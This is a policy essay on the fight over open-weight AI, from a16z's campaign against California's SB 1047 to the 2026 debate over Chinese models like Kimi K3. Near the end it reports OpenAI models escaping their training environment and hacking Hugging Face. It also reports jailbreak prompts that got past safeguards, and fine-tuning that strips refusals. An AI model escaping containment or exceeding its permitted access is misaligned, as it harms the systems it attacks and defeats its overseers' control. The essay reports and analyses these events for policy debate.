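Encryption is a good precedent. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, and much of today's online security depends on it. But Casado is less absolute than the slogan about uses suggests. The same essay credits export restrictions on chips, which apply before anyone has misused one, with "limited but likely positive outcomes".

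The practice of not holding software developers liable also fits this case imperfectly. a16z's lawyers pointed out that a contract usually governs the use of software, and that courts then tend to bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That makes sense between a company and a customer who accepted its terms, but not for the victims of an attack on a water system, who haven't accepted any.

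Much therefore depends on marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing it by identifying a specific threat, establishing how dangerous it already is given existing tools and defences, and then measuring how much danger open models add and how easily defenders could respond. They found that most existing research was too thin to answer these questions. In one of the better studies, RAND reported in January 2024 that teams planning a mock biological attack did about as well with the internet alone as with a chatbot.

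The Commerce Department took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open weights, comparing them with closed models and other technologies. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions at that time, or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Casado could fairly cite the first conclusion against SB 1047, but the second does not support a permanent exemption for open models.

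Casado also defines marginal risk differently, as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology" that requires a fundamental change of policy. This test is much harder to meet. A model that made an existing kind of cyberattack a hundred times more common would pose an enormous marginal risk by Kapoor and Bommasani's definition, but arguably none by Casado's, because the attack isn't new.

SB 1047 did take marginal risk into account. The April text counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and the final text excluded information that was already reasonably accessible. But the bill required a safety plan and tests based on a model's size and cost, without waiting for evidence of marginal risk. Casado and Wiener disagreed mainly on this point, since Casado wanted the evidence before the law, while Wiener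 wanted a law that would make developers produce it.

Casado's evidence was that people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, that far stronger models had since done little harm, and that deepfakes had not swung the 2024 election. Those warnings did prove false, but they concerned models smaller than any the bill covered, and evidence of more serious risk appeared within six months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one of its trials, plans for acquiring such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high when people wrote them with the model as when they had only the internet. Anthropic could keep filters around Claude only because the model is closed.

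The evidence on open models was more reassuring. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. SB 1047 would have required roughly this kind of test. The comparison with other open models also shows a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk, because every published model raises the baseline for the next one, and a long series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each adds very little.

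### The campaign, checked against the text

On June 19, 2024, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with Anjney Midha, another of its general partners. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", predicted that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed", and urged listeners to call their Assembly representatives. Wiener replied on July 1 with *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), an open letter to a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

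Four days later, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published *The Little Tech Agenda*, declaring that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat" to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party, "with all of our resources". On August 2, the firm's chief legal officer replied to Wiener in a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a 14-page letter arguing, among other things, that the bill was unconstitutional.

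Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse." This was false, because perjury requires a person to state something they know to be untrue. a16z's introduction to the Midha interview correctly described the provision as a penalty for misrepresenting a model to the regulator, but Midha then spoke of founders risking "jail time" merely for advancing the technology. In its August letter, a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but argued that officers would have to swear to vague estimates of risk. That might have made officers nervous, but an honest estimate that proves wrong is not perjury. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the amendments removed the perjury clause anyway.

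Wiener answered the charge that the bill was a de facto ban on open releases by saying that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's control and, he believed, always had. The April text does not support this, but by summer he was mostly right. a16z pointed out that the June draft applied the control limit only to "derivatives", not to covered models themselves. But that draft also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty very probably didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, and the final text removed the remaining doubt.

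The rule against releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was a bigger problem than the shutdown requirement. It also applied to modified copies, so it would have effectively banned publishing the weights of a model that became seriously dangerous after cheap fine-tuning. It would not have affected any open model that existed at the time. Midha's "completely crushed" was therefore wrong, and so was Wiener's assurance that the bill "does nothing to stifle" open-source development.

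Wiener wrote that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". a16z answered that many AI startups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill's threshold was based on the computing cost of training one model, and most companies that raise that much don't spend it all on a single training run. a16z also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the amended bill's definition of a developer excluded nearly all of these people. In its letter, a16z counted three existing models above the 3 × 10^25 threshold for fine-tuning, which didn't apply because their developers had trained all three from scratch.

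a16z did find a real gap. The June draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so falling prices could eventually have brought in smaller companies. The August amendments closed it with the $10 million floor. Wiener's "not startups" was also too neat, because a young company with billions of dollars, such as Elon Musk's xAI, could easily train a covered model. Musk supported the bill all the same.

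Wiener also made mistakes about the bill. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only "if a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill also allowed a suit over an imminent threat to public safety. He told companies that leaving California wouldn't help because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. a16z correctly replied that the bill contained no such wording.

### The better case against the bill, and the case for it

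The journalist Timothy Lee made a more careful argument in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written in July. Lee accepted that Wiener had narrowed the bill and that some critics were attacking provisions no longer in it. But he argued that Meta could not stop people from fine-tuning away a future Llama's safeguards, and if one reading of the law exposed the company to large penalties, cautious lawyers would advise it not to release the weights. Startups that had never come near the bill's threshold would then lose the free models they built on. This is the best Little Tech argument against SB 1047, and it holds even if the bill regulates no startups.

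Lee compared a model to a truck, which a terrorist can turn into a bomb with fertiliser and diesel. No manufacturer could certify that this will never happen, and nobody wants to ban trucks. A model that helps attackers may also help many more defenders, but Lee wasn't sure that a court would let Meta count that in its favour. The August change to "reasonable care" helped somewhat, since courts applying that standard normally consider the burden a precaution would impose. But the four factors listed in the bill all concerned the developer's safety work, not the benefits of release.

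According to Understanding AI, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said at a Y Combinator event that month that he would struggle to work out how to meet some of the bill's requirements. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued in Fortune in August that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers, who depend on models that others release. Lee made the same argument about startups. Li was not entirely independent of the campaign, since a16z had invested in her company, World Labs.

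Supporters replied that the bill required little. The leading laboratories had already promised the White House that they would test their models, and SB 1047 made this a legal duty rather than a promise they could drop under competitive pressure. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Lee's prediction about Meta and welcomed it, arguing that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". His argument is persuasive for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but less so for one that a company withholds because its lawyers can't rule out that risk.

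OpenAI and Google, two of the biggest sellers of closed models, opposed SB 1047, which complicated Midha's charge of regulatory capture. Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

### The veto and what replaced it

Newsom (2024) objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of their risks. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting.

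Casado and Midha had criticised the threshold too, and Newsom's call for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" is close to Casado's. But Newsom did not mention open source or open weights in his message. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Newsom's complaint about small models points towards a broader law, which would have reached more startups. Wiener's office responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

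Casado seemed uneasy about the victory. He told a Fortune conference in December that, as a venture capitalist with an obvious bias, he "should be a voice" in the conversation but should not drive it, as he had over SB 1047 (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). He still called the bill the worst of the hundreds of AI bills in the country because it made developers liable, breaking with 30 to 40 years of policy, but he conceded that such liability was "maybe" worth trying for AI.

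Newsom convened a group of experts, with Li as one of its leaders, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill based partly on their recommendations, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the law makes the largest AI companies publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It has no shutdown duty, compulsory audit or general ban on releasing a risky model. A company that publishes weights has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, but SB 53 does not make it pay for what others do with a copy.

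The law left out the liability that Casado had called the worst part of SB 1047, and its revenue test spared nearly every startup. a16z's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, still objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI and encouraged states to take the lead when the federal government should, though he acknowledged that some provisions took account of startups. By then a16z was asking Congress to override such state laws.

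## 2025 and 2026: Chinese open models and the test of the investors' argument

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. R1 matched or beat several leading American models on important benchmarks, Fortune (2025) reported, and it added to worries in Washington about open development's effect on the balance of power. Andreessen welcomed the release, writing on X on January 24 that R1 was, "as open source, a profound gift to the world". Two days later he called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into a space race.

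It is reasonable to call R1 a gift or to call it a Sputnik moment, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Together they imply that Americans should welcome and use a model that shows they are losing a race. Andreessen's 2023 plan had the same problem, because he wanted open models to spread freely and America to dominate AI. It is much easier to want both when the best open models are American.

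R1 did support Andreessen's claim that governments would struggle to suppress AI. DeepSeek trained the model in China despite American limits on chip sales, and a rule that stopped Meta from publishing weights would have done little to restrain DeepSeek. Fortune reported that R1 led OpenAI and other leading companies to change their stance on open models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

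### a16z in Washington

By the summer of 2025 the White House had adopted much of a16z's position. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, called for "leading open models founded on American values" and left developers to decide whether to release their weights. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was then advising the White House on AI. The AI Action Plan said open models had strategic value because they could become global standards. Khosla had also argued that whoever supplies the world's AI gains influence, but concluded that America should keep its best weights private.

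a16z spent heavily on politics too. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for large AI developers and was running for Congress. Brockman's involvement fits badly with a16z's picture of Little Tech fighting a cartel of closed laboratories. If OpenAI wanted regulation to keep startups out, its president had an odd way of getting it. Anthropic, meanwhile, was doubling its spending with a super PAC that supports regulation, according to Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*.

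The firm also wanted Congress to override state laws on AI development. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The case for one national rule is quite good for open weights, because a developer can't keep a downloadable file out of California, so the strictest state would in effect set the rule for everyone. But the moratorium included no federal standard to replace the state laws, so it would have exempted developers from state rules without creating a national one.

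### The order against Anthropic

The toughest federal action came from the administration that a16z's founders had supported. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone.

*The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past a model's safeguards and made it identify a handful of security flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without such prompts. This argument about marginal risk resembles the ones a16z makes for open models. Masnick complains that investors who had backed Trump partly because of Joe Biden's far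 milder AI order now defended this one or kept quiet.

Andreessen did post about regulation that month. According to the news aggregator Coinlive, he joked that today's AI regulators would have banned the horse-drawn carriage, and he sarcastically described the large compliance industry that regulation would bring. In Coinlive's account, he mocked regulation in general, drew no single conclusion and did not directly attack the order.

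He could have cited Anthropic's customers, who lost a product on a Friday evening because of a decision they had no part in. A business running a downloaded model would have kept it. The episode also illustrates the case for closed models, since Anthropic could have withdrawn a truly dangerous model just as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Five weeks later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. Axios put its cost roughly 40 percent lower, while Weber and Renbarger put its price at about a third of what the American laboratories charged. In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI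 efforts* (2026), analysts said the model narrowed America's lead and showed the limits of American chip controls.

White House science chief Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). American companies had also used Moonshot's models to develop their own. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on the earlier Kimi K2.5, and that Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling model on K2.5's outputs. a16z had led early funding rounds for both companies, so it had a direct interest in keeping Chinese weights available.

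Parts of the administration had tried to restrict such models before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered holding American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared the plans would harm innovation blocked them, but Krishnan and others had since left, and K3 revived the idea. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

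On July 20 Martin Casado of a16z distinguished open source from "the Chinese AI situation". The distinction is reasonable, because a hidden backdoor or dependence on a rival government is a problem with where a model comes from and would be just as worrying in a closed Chinese model. An investor can therefore defend publishing weights and still support action against particular Chinese companies. In practice, the two are hard to separate. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings points to "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models that July would have taken the best open models away from American businesses, even if it was not aimed at open source.

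### Who signed what

On July 22, nearly 200 startups wrote to Trump and senior officials, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they warned a ban would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Y Combinator signed the letter, and the group called itself the Little Tech Association, borrowing a16z's phrase "Little Tech".

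a16z itself signed a second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. An early version carried 25 names, and Khosla Ventures was not among them. The list grew to 77, including Google and OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

The signatories concede more than Andreessen did in 2023. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that nobody controls a model after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside testers will find flaws a single company would miss. They ask the government to widen access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones. They never mention China, so by signing, a16z opposed restrictions on open models in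 general without committing itself on Chinese models.

Investors and founders disagreed about this in public. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, urged American companies to invest in open models instead of worrying about China. Parker Conrad, who runs the software company Rippling, accused "politically-connected growth investors" of protecting their stakes in Anthropic. Khosla had blamed immigration policy for K3. Weber and Renbarger note that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, which helps explain why. OpenAI's position was less clear. It signed the letter the same week that Dean Ball, one of its policy leaders, wrote that he expected the government to put "large amounts of regulatory risk" on companies using Chinese models. Weber and Renbarger wondered whether he also wanted this.

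Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on July 27 in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his main fears, because China's army could use an unpublished model and people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

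He also disputes the letter's claim about defenders, since he expects defence against a weaponised virus to take years even when everything goes well.

Amodei's argument against a ban is convincing, and it runs against his company's commercial interest. The tests he proposes would probably still be harder for open models to pass, since a closed developer can filter what users ask, while a competent tester would strip an open model's safeguards first. That may well be the correct result. This disadvantage also helps explain why Sacks was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture in August, in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Sacks argued that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules Amodei wanted. That objection is weaker than it sounds, since Amodei praised proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from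 startups and universities.

The White House mostly sided with the signatories. In early August it finished a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios reported that the text includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models already released. The framework did not settle what to do about Chinese models, and on November 4 Moonshot published the weights of a stronger one, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

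### Can open models spread freely and China still lose?

Americans could rescue the 2023 plan by publishing better open models, as Thompson (2026) argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* and as the Action Plan also proposed. Khosla had objected that China would download them. His objection is weak for now, because an American open model that only matches the best Chinese one gives Chinese laboratories little they don't already have. It would be strong again if American companies published a model well ahead of Kimi. A company that spends billions on training also needs a reason to give the model away, and admiration from investors probably isn't enough.

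Another answer is to welcome open models wherever they come from, which is the most faithful to Andreessen's demand for no barriers whatsoever and to his remark about a gift. But it means giving up on dominance, or redefining it as having the businesses that make the best use of AI. It also depends on the Chinese government allowing the models to be released abroad. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the government was weighing export restrictions of its own. Americans would keep the models they had already downloaded, but might not get new ones.

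The remaining option is to restrict only Chinese models, which Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* considers as American policy. This abandons the demand for no barriers, but a narrow restriction makes sense because a government has good reason to keep a model that might serve a foreign state's interests out of a power station, even if the model is free. A broad ban would do little about misuse, for the reason Amodei gives.

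Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model pass safety tests before it can enter the American market. This proposal has the same difficulty, because lawful businesses would avoid a model that failed, but criminals could still download it. Amodei recognises this and says testing would have to be global, with China taking part.

### Is containment futile?

In 2023, Andreessen claimed that only a world government could suppress AI. Current figures partly support him. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Closed development and chip controls have failed to keep advanced AI away from the public or from China.

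The gap is larger in hacking and related skills, which matter most for security. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open models trailed by six to seven months in these skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so the gap may since have narrowed.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos gives some idea of what defenders can do with a six-month head start. The company first offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and patch holes in their software before others got similar tools. Six months is long enough to fix a widely used browser or operating system, but much too short for hospital equipment and factory controllers that nobody updates and, by Amodei's estimate, far too short for a new vaccine. The head start also helps only if the closed developer shares its model with defenders early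 and they then do the work.

So containment achieves a delay of months, which is valuable in cybersecurity. Andreessen's argument fails to the extent that he dismisses this delay. But those who want to restrict open weights can't plan as though the delay were permanent, and the restrictions have drawbacks for as long as they last.

A ban on Chinese models would be easier to enforce against companies than against individuals. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can download the weights. However, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most businesses would rent the model from a cloud company, which Washington can regulate.

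### Is misuse manageable?

In the first official test of K3, British and American government testers jointly found that it was significantly less capable at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

An earlier American evaluation had less reassuring results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American reference models. These compliance rates indicate little about whether the answers were useful. They also matter less for open models, since fine-tuning can remove their refusals.

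A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered text relevant to biological weapons. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with conventional safeguards, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and they were far smaller than K3.

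Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), but the previous model had scored only 33 percent. General progress therefore added far more hacking ability than the filtering took away. This is probably because finding a security flaw draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer, whereas few users need a model to know about weaponising viruses. The higher score also means that July's reassuring test result was soon out of date.

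The best evidence for the investors' side is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its newest models had escaped their training environment and hacked Hugging Face while trying to solve a problem. According to Weber and Renbarger, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help Hugging Face counter the attack because of their guardrails, so its security team turned to GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Closed developers could fix this by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, but a team under attack has no time to apply for access, and in this case the attacker was a closed company's product. The incident supports the claim that defenders need open models, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more from them than attackers do, and no one has measured that yet.

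### Do startups depend on Chinese models?

The investors have support on this point from people who disagree with them about policy. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report warning that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open models, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor. They found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

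That is good evidence that companies use Chinese models, but it doesn't show that they depend on them. Airbnb and DoorDash are large enough to pay for something else. Casado estimated in 2025 that 20 to 30 percent of startups used open models and that about 80 percent of those used Chinese ones, or roughly a fifth of all startups. The warning that a ban would kill hundreds of companies came from the companies themselves, and it was more plausible in July than it is now. By Raschka's figures, a startup that had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would lose about three months of progress. It would also have to redo its fine-tuning and testing, which could hurt a small company badly, but most could probably survive.
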